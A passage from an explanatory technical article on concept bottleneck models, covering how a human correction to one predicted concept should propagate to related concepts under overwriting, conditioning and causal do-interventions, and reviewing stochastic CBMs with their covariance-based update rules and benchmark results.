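# Changing one concept in a neural network: when related concepts should change too, and when the change is damage

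## What changing one concept can mean for the others

Some neural networks reach an answer through properties that people can name and check, and they let a person change one of those properties while the network is in use. If a radiologist notices that the network has mistaken an artifact on a knee X-ray for a bone spur, she can set "bone spur" to absent, and the network recomputes its diagnosis. Researchers call such a property a concept. A model predicts concepts, such as "has bronchitis" or a bird's "yellow crown", from its input or represents them in its internal activations. An edit is any deliberate change to a concept's value inside a model.

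Concepts usually vary together. Smokers, for example, have bronchitis and stained fingers more often than other people do. Anyone who changes one concept therefore also has to decide whether to change the related ones. Leaving them unchanged may give the model a combination of values that hardly any patient has, while changing them all may overwrite a value that the radiologist knew was correct. Researchers have proposed several rules for handling the related concepts, and these rules give different results even for a patient described by only four concepts.

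### The concept bottleneck model

Much of this work builds on *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its prediction in two steps. A network g maps the input x, for instance the pixels of an X-ray, to a list of predicted concepts ĉ. A second, much smaller network f maps those concepts to a predicted label ŷ:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The input can affect the label only through the concepts, hence the name "bottleneck". Training requires examples with the input, the true concept values and the true label. Koh and colleagues built one such model from 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts (bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and so on) and the severity of osteoarthritis as the label. Another sorted 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. Forcing everything through the concepts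 did not make predictions much worse. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a severity scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The design allows a correction, an edit in which a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value. Papers often call this a ground-truth intervention. In the X-ray model, the person overwrites one entry of ĉ, and f runs again on the altered list. The network g does not run again, so the other concepts keep their values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by looking up recorded labels, so this figure assumes a corrector who always agrees with the record.

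The bird model needs one more step, because a person answers yes or no, while the model's f takes logits, the raw scores that the sigmoid function turns into probabilities. Koh and colleagues therefore set the concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for a yes, and to the 5th percentile for a no. They also grouped attributes that describe one property. "Wing is red" and "wing is black" are separate concepts in the model, but a person who looks at the wing gives a single answer about its colour, so the experimenters set the whole group from that answer. So even the original design let some concepts change together, but only within groups that the experimenters had defined themselves.

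Correcting a concept can make predictions worse for a reason unrelated to the other concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained g and f jointly on the X-rays and gave the concepts too little weight, the bottleneck units came to match their named concepts less well, and supplying true values then slightly raised the error. When they instead trained f on true concept values from the start, the model did a little worse with no corrections but best when a person corrected all ten concepts.

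Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, write the overwrite-only rule as a formula. Before the edit, the model's distribution over all concepts is a product with one factor per concept. After a correction of concept j it becomes

P(c₁, …, cₖ | x) = P\*(cⱼ | x) × ∏ P(cᵢ | x), with the product over every i other than j,

where P\* puts all its weight on the true value. One factor changes and the rest stay. Their complaint is that this ignores how concepts depend on one another, and De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same complaint with the example of smoke and fire: a model that treats the two as independent gains nothing about fire when someone corrects it about smoke.

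Koh and colleagues study changes to a predicted value "within the model, not on that concept in reality". In their example, swelling of the knee correlates closely with the grade of a patient's arthritis. Making a knee swell would not give anyone arthritis, but if the model wrongly predicts that a knee is not swollen, correcting that prediction can still improve its estimate of the arthritis, because swelling is good evidence.

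### Causal graphs, conditioning and the do-intervention

Evidence and causation differ in the swelling case, and each has its own mathematics. A causal graph has a node for each variable, an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no loops. A variable's direct and indirect causes are upstream of it, and its effects are downstream.

A structural causal model adds equations to the graph. Each variable gets its value from its direct causes, or parents, and from a background term that stands for everything the modeller left out:

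vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, insists that such an equation runs one way. If a symptom equals some multiple of the disease plus noise, algebra permits solving for the disease, and a careless reader of the rearranged line could conclude that symptoms produce diseases. The arrow rules that out. In Pearl's account the missing arrows carry the strong claims, too: an arrow only allows that there may be an effect, while its absence commits the modeller to there being none. If the background terms are independent of one another, the probability of any full set of values breaks into a product, one factor for each variable given its parents:

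P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Conditioning means updating the probabilities of other variables because one variable's value has become known. The formula is the ordinary one:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Conditioning on a variable can change the probabilities of both its causes and its effects. For example, learning that a patient has a disease raises the probability of its symptom, and seeing the symptom raises the probability of the disease.

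A do-intervention forces a variable to a value and cuts its dependence on its causes. Pearl's notation is do(X = x₀). One deletes the equation for X, writes X = x₀ in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. In the product, the factor for X disappears:

P(all other variables | do(X = x₀)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every variable except X, with X fixed at x₀

Intervening on X changes nothing upstream of it, since the factors for upstream variables stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose knob is on high, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low by a means that bypasses the knob and the igniter, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays the same. A cook who merely sees a low flame, however, has reason to suspect that the gas level is low. *Some models are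 useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) explains that an intervention removes a variable's links to its parents in the graph, while conditioning leaves the graph unchanged.

Observational data are enough, in principle, for conditioning, but they almost never determine the effects of interventions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) proves this as part of a more general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, under which data of one kind virtually always leave questions of a higher kind undetermined. Determining the effects of an intervention requires the causal graph or an experiment.

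### One patient, three rules

In this example, a model has processed a patient's chest X-ray. The causal graph over the model's four concepts has three arrows: smoking causes bronchitis, smoking causes yellow fingers, and bronchitis causes breathlessness. The numbers here are illustrative, and each is a probability the model assigns to this patient given the X-ray.

The patient smokes with probability 0.3. Bronchitis has probability 0.6 if the patient smokes and 0.2 if not. Yellow fingers have probability 0.5 if the patient smokes and 0.05 if not. Breathlessness has probability 0.7 with bronchitis and 0.1 without. The model therefore gives bronchitis a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. The same kind of sum gives 0.19 for yellow fingers and 0.29 for breathlessness.

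Now a doctor sets bronchitis to true.

| Concept | Before the edit | Overwriting | Conditioning | do(bronchitis = true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Bronchitis | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow fingers | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Breathlessness | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Overwriting changes only the entry for bronchitis. The patient's probability of bronchitis becomes 1, but their probability of breathlessness stays at 0.29, even though the model's probability of breathlessness for people with bronchitis is 0.70.

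Conditioning on bronchitis changes the probabilities of both smoking and yellow fingers. Before the edit, the probability that the patient both smoked and had bronchitis was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the total probability of bronchitis was 0.32, so the probability of smoking becomes 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.56. The probability of yellow fingers rises to 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.30. It rises because bronchitis is a sign of smoking, which stains fingers, and not because bronchitis stains them itself.

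The do-intervention cuts the arrow from smoking to bronchitis. The probability of smoking stays at 0.30 and that of stained fingers at 0.19, because giving someone bronchitis doesn't make them smoke. The probability of breathlessness changes to 0.70.

Conditioning and the do-intervention give the same probability of breathlessness here only because bronchitis is the sole route from smoking to breathlessness. Suppose smoking also caused breathlessness directly, and a patient with bronchitis was breathless with probability 0.9 if a smoker and 0.7 if not. Conditioning would then give 0.81 and the do-intervention 0.76, because conditioning on bronchitis raises the probability that the patient smokes and forcing bronchitis on the patient does not. So the two rules can differ downstream as well as upstream.

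The two rules give the same results when the edited concept has no causes in the graph and shares no hidden causes with the other concepts. Setting smoker to true, for example, gives bronchitis 0.60, yellow fingers 0.50 and breathlessness 0.46 under both rules. The most common examples in the literature are of this type, so they can't show which rule a method follows. Chen and Zhao motivate their method by saying that knowing a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer, which is true under either rule. A more informative test is the reverse case, whether learning that a patient has lung cancer raises the probability that the patient smokes.

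### What the edit is for

None of the three columns is right in itself. It depends on what the doctor was doing when she changed the value.

Suppose she was reporting a fact. Another test has shown that the patient has bronchitis, which the model had put at 0.32. The patient hasn't changed, but the model has better information and should condition on it, moving smoking to 0.56. Overwriting only the bronchitis value loses part of what her report implies, and she would have to make further corrections by hand to recover it. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues for spreading corrections because leaving highly correlated concepts unchanged makes both the concepts and the final label less accurate than they could be. Conditioning also preserves what she has already confirmed. If she had established earlier that the patient never smoked, conditioning on both facts would keep smoking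 at zero and put yellow fingers at 0.05.

De Felice and colleagues instead describe corrections as a special case of do-interventions, in which the value forced on the concept happens to be the true one. Their model sends the effect of a correction downstream only, because they worry about spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but fail when circumstances change. In one of their tests, every odd digit is green in training and every even digit is green at test time. A model that had learned to infer "odd" from "green" would get the parity wrong each time somebody corrected the colour. This is a good reason to be careful about which dependences a model relies on, but a correction is still a report of the concept's value, not an intervention on it. The link between smoking and bronchitis is causal, not spurious, yet a downstream-only model ignores the evidence about smoking when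 a doctor reports bronchitis. How much this matters depends on the application, and it may not matter at all if the diagnosis depends only on concepts downstream of the corrected one.

Suppose instead that the doctor wants to know whether this patient would breathe more easily without bronchitis. She should then use the do-intervention. Setting do(bronchitis = false) lowers breathlessness to 0.10 and leaves smoking at 0.30. Conditioning on the absence of bronchitis also gives 0.10 for breathlessness, but it lowers smoking to 0.18 and yellow fingers to 0.13, which is wrong here because treating bronchitis doesn't change whether the patient smokes. De Felice and colleagues describe the same hazard in predicting the label. A flat model that explains a lung cancer diagnosis by "cough" and "smoking" together can suggest that less coughing would mean less cancer.

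Her third possible purpose is to test the model. In Koh and colleagues' example, she asks whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had not classified the joint space as too narrow. Overwriting is the right tool for this question because it leaves related concepts unchanged, which lets her see how much f relies on one entry. If smoking changed along with bronchitis, she could not tell which of the two had changed the diagnosis.

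Another way to test a model, easily confused with this one, is to ask how it would respond to a similar patient who really had no bronchitis. That patient would breathe differently and have a different X-ray. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) deals with this question, and its method first requires a reliable model of how the concepts cause one another in the real world. The test then uses a do-intervention, which changes the concept in the causal model and lets its effects follow, to see what the network predicts for the result. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) distinguishes work that edits concepts to improve or steer a prediction from work in which an edit has to simulate how a given classifier would behave on altered inputs.

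A change in an unedited concept is *intended propagation* if the stated purpose of the edit calls for it, and *collateral change* if not. The rise in the smoking concept from 0.30 to 0.56 is intended propagation when the doctor reports a diagnosis, but collateral change when she asks about the effects of treatment or probes what f relies on. Breathlessness should change for the report and the treatment question, but not for the probe. An edit can also fail by leaving a concept unchanged when it should have changed, as overwriting does when the doctor reports a diagnosis. Counting only collateral changes misses this failure.

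The definitions depend on a stated purpose, and much of the research doesn't state one. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten datasets that researchers use most to develop CBMs and found that in five of them, including the bird photographs, correcting a concept has no clear practical stake. Without knowing why someone is editing a bird's wing colour, we can't say whether its crown colour should change too. The paper also distinguishes two things a user may do, with skin lesions as the example. In confirmation, the user sees that a detector has reported dots on unmarked skin and sets "dots" to absent. In manipulation, the user alters the image, for instance by enhancing faint dots until the detector picks them up. Manipulation is not an edit in the sense used here, because it changes the input and all the detectors then run on the new image. Other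 concepts may change simply because their detectors respond to the same pixels.

### What the input has already settled

When the doctor reports bronchitis, the model also has the X-ray, so the probability of another concept should be P(cᵢ | cⱼ, x), which takes both the correction and the input into account. Using P(cᵢ | cⱼ), the probability for patients in general, would be a mistake. The model's predictions already reflect what the X-ray showed about bronchitis and smoking together, and applying a population-wide correlation would count some of that evidence twice.

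Suppose the patient's file also includes a smoking history, so that the model puts smoking at 0.98 before any edit. The link between smoking and bronchitis is unchanged, but when the doctor sets bronchitis to true, conditioning moves smoking only from 0.98 to 0.99 and yellow fingers from 0.49 to 0.50, because the model was already almost certain about smoking. If the file contained a sharp photograph of clean hands, yellow fingers would start near zero and should stay there after the edit. Correcting one concept should change another only to the extent that the two remain dependent after the model has taken in the input.

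Overwriting gives the same result as conditioning if the concepts are independent given the input. P(cᵢ | cⱼ, x) then equals P(cᵢ | x), so conditioning changes only the corrected entry, and Chen and Zhao's product formula is exact. This independence may nearly hold for a clear photograph of a bird with every attribute visible. It fails when the input leaves a shared cause uncertain, as the X-ray does with smoking. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) gives an example from its own architecture, in which layers of concepts build on one another by logical rules. Two concepts in a layer that both draw on the same earlier concept remain dependent even given the input, so the independence assumption is wrong for them.

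Designers who want a correction to one concept to update the others therefore try to learn the remaining dependence between concepts. One approach predicts, for each input, how the concept logits vary together, and uses that learned covariance to update them all when a person corrects one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends this approach to unnamed variables. Another approach learns a directed graph over the concepts and passes the correction along its edges.

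The input is harder to handle under a do-intervention, because an X-ray is itself an effect of the disease. Chen and Zhao use Bayes' rule to show that, when concept j is forced to a value, the distribution of the concepts given the input is proportional to the product of two terms: the probability of the concepts under the intervention, and the probability of the input given the concepts under the intervention. A causal graph over the concepts supplies the first term. If the concepts are the only direct causes of the image, the second term is the same as it would be without the intervention, and the model can compute the distribution. Usually, though, nobody knows what else shaped the image, and there are no images produced under the intervention to learn from. Chen and Zhao therefore use an approximation that combines the network's predictions from the input with the causal model's distribution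 over the concepts.

The calculation for the patient avoids the problem by assuming that the X-ray was taken before the imagined change, so it still counts as evidence about whether he smokes, and that the probability of breathlessness given bronchitis is correct for him. For a deployed model, data must support both assumptions.

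## Stochastic concept bottleneck models: spreading a correction through learned covariance

When a person corrects "primary colour: yellow" on a photograph of a yellow warbler, a bird that is yellow all over, an ordinary CBM doesn't change its estimate for "yellow crown". *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model, the SCBM, that raises the crown estimate too. The SCBM predicts a score for each concept and which scores are likely to be wrong together. When a person corrects one concept, it uses those predicted links to update all the others. This update is a learned approximation to conditioning, which is the appropriate rule when the person is reporting a fact.

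### A normal distribution over the logits

An ordinary CBM computes one logit per concept. An SCBM treats the logits as uncertain and predicts a normal distribution over all of them at once:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

Here η is the list of concept logits, μ(x) is their means, and Σ(x) is their covariance matrix. A diagonal entry Σᵢᵢ is the variance of one logit and measures the model's uncertainty about it. An off-diagonal entry Σᵢₖ is positive if the two logits tend to be above or below their means together. The model draws a set of logits, then draws each concept separately, with probability sigmoid(ηᵢ) of being present. An ordinary CBM assumes that the concepts are independent given the image, while an SCBM assumes only that they are independent given the logits, so Σ represents any dependence between concepts that remains once the image is known.

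The covariance describes the uncertainty that remains after the network has processed the image. The covariance between the body and crown logits can be close to zero for a bird in full view, but a large covariance makes sense if a leaf hides the crown.

To train the model, Vandenhirtz and colleagues draw M = 100 sets of logits for every image. Each draw is η = μ + Lε, where ε is random noise and L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ. The network outputs L directly, which guarantees a valid covariance matrix. The noise enters separately, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both μ and L. The loss has three terms:

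loss = −log [ (1/M) Σₘ ∏ᵢ p(cᵢ | ηᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾) ] + λ₁ × (label loss) + λ₂ × (penalty on the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹)

The first term trains the covariance because the model multiplies over the concepts before it averages over the draws. Suppose two concepts are both present. In one model, half the draws give both concepts a probability of 0.9 and the other half give both 0.1, so the average product is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. In a second model, every draw gives 0.9 to one concept and 0.1 to the other, with each concept getting 0.9 in half the draws, so the average product is 0.09. Each concept has an average probability of 0.5 in both models, but the loss is much lower for the first, whose draws get the two concepts right together.

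The label loss compares the true label with the average prediction over the M draws. The label predictor receives hard values, 0 or 1, instead of logits, because logits can carry information about the image unrelated to the named concept (leakage). Since hard values have no useful gradient, training uses a standard approximation, straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, to pass gradients through the sampling step.

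The penalty applies to the inverse of the covariance, Σ⁻¹, called the precision matrix. An off-diagonal entry of this matrix is zero when two logits are independent once all the others are fixed. In the patient example, yellow fingers and bronchitis are correlated only through smoking, so if the variables were normally distributed, the entry linking them would be zero even though their covariance is not. Penalising the off-diagonal entries therefore pushes the model towards a small number of direct links and guards against overfitting. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the model was not very sensitive to the strength of the penalty, although it overfitted slightly without one.

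They also offer two kinds of covariance. The per-input version, called amortized, predicts a new matrix for each image. The shared version, called global, uses one matrix for the whole dataset, starting from the covariance estimated from the data. People can plot and inspect a shared matrix, which for the birds gives one map of correlations among all 112 concepts. But the matrix is the same whether a bird's crown is hidden or clearly visible. Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the per-input version unless there is good reason to think that the dependences between concepts are fixed.

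The number of entries in either matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. The 112 bird concepts need 6,328 distinct entries, and the largest set tested, with 892 concepts, needs 398,278.

### From one corrected logit to the others

Suppose a person has corrected the concepts in a set S, and call the remaining concepts R. The model assigns logits η′ to the corrected concepts and then applies the standard formulas for a normal distribution when some of its variables are known:

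new mean of R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

new covariance of R = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

For a single corrected concept i and one other concept k, these reduce to:

new mean of ηₖ = μₖ + (Σₖᵢ / Σᵢᵢ) × (η′ᵢ − μᵢ)

new variance of ηₖ = Σₖₖ − Σₖᵢ² / Σᵢᵢ

The model shifts the mean of each logit in R in proportion to how far the corrected logit moved from its own mean. The multiplier is the covariance between the two logits divided by the variance of the corrected one. The model then samples hard values for the concepts in R from the updated distribution. The label predictor receives the corrected concepts as the 0 or 1 that the person entered, so η′ᵢ affects only how far the other logits move.

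The person's yes or no still has to be converted into a logit. Koh and colleagues use the 95th or 5th percentile of the training values, but this rule can fail to meet two requirements set by Vandenhirtz and colleagues.

A correction must always move the concept's predicted probability toward the person's answer, but setting the logit to a percentile of its training values can move it the wrong way. Suppose a concept is present in a tenth of the training images, and the model ranks those images above the others. The 95th percentile, which a "yes" would assign, is then the median logit among the images that have the concept. For about half of them, the model's own logit is already higher, so confirming the concept would lower its logit, and the formula would push positively correlated concepts down when they should go up.

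The shift also must not be "too large", because a very large shift in one logit would outweigh the model's predictions for all the other concepts.

To meet both requirements, they choose the logits that make the person's answers most probable, subject to two limits. Each corrected logit may move only in the direction of the answer, and the corrected logits together must stay inside the 99% confidence region of the predicted normal distribution:

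−2 [ log p(η′_S | μ_S, Σ_SS) − log p(μ_S | μ_S, Σ_SS) ] ≤ χ²(d, 0.99)

Here d is the number of corrected concepts and χ²(d, 0.99) is the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. For one concept the condition is (η′ − μ)² / Σᵢᵢ ≤ 6.63, so the logit can move by at most 2.576 standard deviations. Since a higher logit always makes "present" more probable, the best point lies at the edge of the region. For several concepts the region is an ellipsoid, and a numerical optimiser finds the best point.

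In the warbler photograph, suppose the logit for "primary colour: yellow" has mean −1 and the logit for "yellow crown" has mean −0.5. Both have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The model predicts a probability of 0.27 for a yellow primary colour and 0.38 for a yellow crown, so it classifies both as absent. A person then corrects the primary colour to yellow.

- The primary-colour logit moves from −1 to −1 + 2.576 = 1.58.
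- The crown logit moves from −0.5 to −0.5 + 0.8 × 2.576 = 1.56.
- The variance of the crown logit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

The probability of a yellow crown, computed at the mean, rises from 0.38 to 0.83. The model now predicts a yellow crown even though nobody corrected that concept.

Because the method uses 2.576 standard deviations, a single correction moves every other logit by 2.576 × its own standard deviation × its correlation with the corrected logit, regardless of the corrected logit's starting mean. If the model had put the primary-colour logit at 4, a probability of 0.98, and the person had confirmed it, the crown's probability would still rise from 0.38 to 0.83. This conflicts with the principle that a report should have little effect on other concepts when it gives the model almost no new information.

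The size of the jump also differs from what the model's own distribution implies. The rule conditions on a particular logit value, but the person has reported only that the concept is present, which is weaker information. With the numbers above, averaging over the uncertainty in both logits gives a yellow crown a probability of 0.40 before the report. The exact probability of a yellow crown given a yellow primary colour is the average of sigmoid(η₁) × sigmoid(η₂) divided by the average of sigmoid(η₁), where η₁ is the logit for the primary colour and η₂ is the logit for the crown. That is 0.150 / 0.303 = 0.49, whereas the SCBM's rule gives 0.81 on the same averaged scale. The gap narrows if the network predicts large variances, because the sigmoid then works almost like a yes-or-no threshold. Still, the rule deliberately gives a correction more weight than it has as evidence, and whether that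 helps has to be tested.

### When the person is wrong

Now suppose the warbler photograph is really of a brown bird, and the person misjudged its primary colour in poor light. The model was right about both the primary colour and the crown. The mistaken correction overwrites the primary colour with a wrong value and raises the crown's probability from 0.38 to 0.83, which makes the crown wrong too. The SCBM now has two wrong concepts, where an ordinary CBM would have one. Other concepts that correlate with the primary colour also shift. At unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, any concept that started with a probability above 0.11 ends up above one half.

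The person can repair the crown by checking it and entering "no", which fixes its value at 0. She would have to do the same for every other concept that moved, or notice the original mistake and withdraw it. The formula has no term for how reliable she is, and the closest thing is the confidence level. A 90% region would limit the shift to 1.645 standard deviations, and the crown would reach only 0.69. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tried several levels and found that higher ones gave only slightly better results, but their simulated person always gave the recorded value. They leave user uncertainty to future work.

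There is evidence that mistaken corrections hurt a model's performance even when they don't spread to other concepts. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies CBMs trained on concept labels that contain errors, and it also tests the effect of deliberately wrong corrections. When a model had learned from clean labels, correcting every concept raised its accuracy to 99.8%. But the paper reports that even slight errors in the corrections could cause "pronounced additional loss", and for that reason it questions whether correction by experts is practical.

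*REC-CBM* (2026) reports larger effects in a model that grades students' written answers using the items of a marking rubric as its concepts. On one dataset, the model graded 70% of answers correctly before any edits. Entering the most damaging wrong values for four rubric items reduced accuracy to 27.5%, and entering random values reduced it to 37.5%. On a second dataset, either kind of error on eight items cut accuracy from 64% to about 30%. Entering true values raised accuracy, so the model was using the corrections properly, which is also why wrong values did so much harm.

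Neither experiment used an SCBM. The arithmetic implies that each mistake would reach more concepts in an SCBM, but how much this would reduce accuracy hasn't been measured. The standard tests may also include unnoticed mistaken corrections, because the simulated person copies the dataset's concept labels, and Skirzyński and colleagues list the bird dataset among those with noisy labels.

### Results in 2024

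Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared the two kinds of SCBM with a concept embedding model, an autoregressive CBM, and an ordinary CBM with hard concept values. The concept embedding model represents each concept by a pair of learned vectors instead of a single number. The autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it.

They used three datasets. The first was synthetic, with 50,000 examples and 100 concepts, whose logits they drew from a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The second was CUB, Koh and colleagues' set of bird photographs. The third was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small images in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has no concept labels, so they took 143 concepts that the language model GPT-3 had generated for an earlier study and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to label whether each concept was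 present.

This table gives the accuracy before any corrections, as concept accuracy / label accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Synthetic | CUB birds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM (hard) | 61.4 / 58.4 | 95.0 / 67.7 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 61.4 / 58.0 | 95.1 / 69.6 | 85.1 / 72.2 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 62.2 / 59.6 | 95.3 / 69.2 | 85.3 / 68.9 |
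| SCBM, shared covariance | 61.6 / 58.4 | 95.0 / 68.2 | 85.9 / 70.7 |
| SCBM, per-input covariance | 62.4 / 59.0 | 95.2 / 69.9 | 86.0 / 71.7 |

The differences are small, and no model wins everywhere. Learning a covariance neither costs nor gains much so long as nobody edits anything.

The per-input SCBM estimated its own uncertainty better than the ordinary CBM on the two image datasets. Expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 1.9% for the per-input SCBM and 2.4% for the CBM on CUB, and 2.2% and 4.9% on CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, the autoregressive model had the lowest error, 13.5%, compared with 15.6% for the per-input SCBM. Calibration also affects corrections, because in the main experiments the simulated person checked concepts in order of uncertainty, starting with the one whose probability was closest to 0.5.

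The researchers measured concept accuracy and label accuracy after each correction. In the ordinary CBM, concept accuracy rises only because the person replaces wrong entries one by one. It rose much more steeply in the SCBMs on all three datasets, and the difference must come from concepts that nobody corrected. The SCBMs' label accuracy also rose faster, and their lead was clearest after only a few corrections, the most realistic case for a busy user. The SCBM with a per-input covariance did better on the images, and the one with a shared covariance did slightly better on the synthetic data. The autoregressive CBM beat the ordinary one but matched the SCBMs in label accuracy only when the person had corrected nearly all the concepts. The concept embedding model responded less well to corrections.

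When the simulated person checked concepts in random order, every curve was flatter, though the SCBMs still led. On CIFAR-10, the first few random corrections improved the SCBMs' concept predictions but not their class predictions. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attributed this to noise in the concept labels from CLIP.

The SCBMs were also fast to run. All five models took about the same time per training epoch on CUB. Evaluating the autoregressive CBM on the test set took 15 times as long as evaluating the others because it must sample its concepts one at a time.

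The synthetic test favors this method because its data have the form that the SCBM assumes. The researchers built the covariance as WWᵀ + D, where W has ten columns and D adds a little independent variance to each concept. This is mathematically equivalent to having ten hidden factors drive all 100 concepts, so no concept needs to cause another. Learning that one concept is present gives evidence about the hidden factors, and therefore about other concepts, so it is correct to update those too. If someone forced a single concept to change while the factors stayed the same, no other concept should change.

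The curves for all three datasets show averages over many concepts, so they can hide collateral change. If a correction fixes three unedited concepts and spoils one, the average still rises. Vandenhirtz and colleagues don't report how many correct predictions became wrong when their method spread a correction.

### Adding a covariance to a finished model

An SCBM has to learn its means and covariance together, which is a problem for anyone who already has a working CBM. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) kept a trained CBM frozen, used its concept logits as the means, and trained only a small added module to predict the covariance. They trained the module either on ordinary predictions or on predictions made after simulated corrections to a random fifth of the concepts.

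They tested only on CUB. The area columns below summarise each curve of accuracy against corrections as one number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The three models with a covariance use the shared kind.

| Model | Label accuracy | Label area | Concept area | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 0.983 | 7,204 s |
| SCBM trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 0.987 | 8,134 s |
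| Post-hoc, ordinary training | 68.4% | 0.968 | 0.986 | 740 s |
| Post-hoc, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 0.987 | 14,084 s |

Adding the module took about a tenth of the time needed to train an SCBM and gave nearly the same benefit over the whole curve, though the SCBM trained from scratch was ahead for the first few corrections. In this rerun, the shared-covariance SCBM started about two points below the ordinary CBM in label accuracy. In 2024 it had started half a point above, so the claim that learning a covariance does not reduce label accuracy is less secure for the shared version. The per-input SCBM reached 68.6% in the rerun, above the ordinary CBM.

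Switching off the added module restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues see this as an advantage in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the original model. A doctor can also leave the module on when she wants her correction to spread to related concepts, as a report should, or switch it off to test how much the diagnosis depends on a single entry.

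Hoffmann and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the corrected logit. The "hard" rule uses a probability very near 0 or 1. The "simple percentile" rule uses a probability of 0.05 or 0.95. The "empirical percentile" rule is the one that Koh and colleagues used, and the last is the confidence region. Here are the areas for concept accuracy / label accuracy when the simulated person picks concepts at random:

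| Rule for the corrected logit | Ordinary CBM | SCBM, shared | SCBM, per-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.966 / 0.893 | 0.970 / 0.909 | 0.979 / 0.923 |
| Simple percentile | 0.966 / 0.885 | 0.915 / 0.839 | 0.951 / 0.910 |
| Empirical percentile | 0.964 / 0.893 | 0.964 / 0.901 | 0.978 / 0.923 |
| Confidence region | not applicable | 0.972 / 0.896 | 0.979 / 0.920 |

No rule is best in every case, which weakens the 2024 finding that the confidence region works better than the empirical percentile. Hoffmann and colleagues advise testing the rules on one's own data.

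In the simple-percentile row, the shared-covariance SCBM did worse than a CBM that spreads nothing, even though every value the simulated person supplied was correct by the dataset's labels. A likely cause is that confirming a concept can lower the model's confidence in it, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues' first requirement rules out. On CUB about 95% of the concept predictions are already right, so a concept picked at random nearly always needs only confirming. If the model had it at 0.99 and the rule converts the person's "yes" to 0.95, its logit falls from 4.6 to 2.9, and the correlated concepts shift in the wrong direction. In an ordinary CBM the same rule does little harm because no other concept changes.

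Later comparisons by other researchers are mixed. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) confirms that corrections are more effective in SCBMs than in ordinary CBMs, where error can rise after several corrections because the concept scores carry unrelated information. The paper's own design, MCBM, limits that unrelated information directly and did better than SCBMs when a person corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal photographs with 85 concepts, all the models responded about equally well to corrections.

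*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in October 2026, also uses the SCBM as a baseline. On AwA2, the SCBM's average concept ROC-AUC (the chance that it scores an image with a concept higher than an image without it) fell slightly after the first corrections and recovered only as the person corrected more. The corrections matched the labels, so spreading them must have made the predictions for some uncorrected concepts worse. The SCBM's ROC-AUC started at 99.2%, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. The experiment also used the empirical-percentile rule, which can move a prediction in the wrong direction when a person confirms one that was already confident. The paper doesn't test whether this rule caused the drop.

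### Corrections that move unnamed variables

All these models assume that the named concepts contain what the label depends on, but often they don't. In the October 2026 paper, Marcou and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB and 9 of the 85 in AwA2. With so few concepts, the SCBM's label accuracy was 49.0% on CUB and 68.4% on AwA2, compared with 64.8% and 92.5% for an ordinary unrestricted network.

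The usual remedy is a residual, a set of extra, unnamed variables that the network can use in any way. The residual improves accuracy but complicates corrections, because the label now depends on variables that a person cannot check and that normally stay the same when she corrects a concept.

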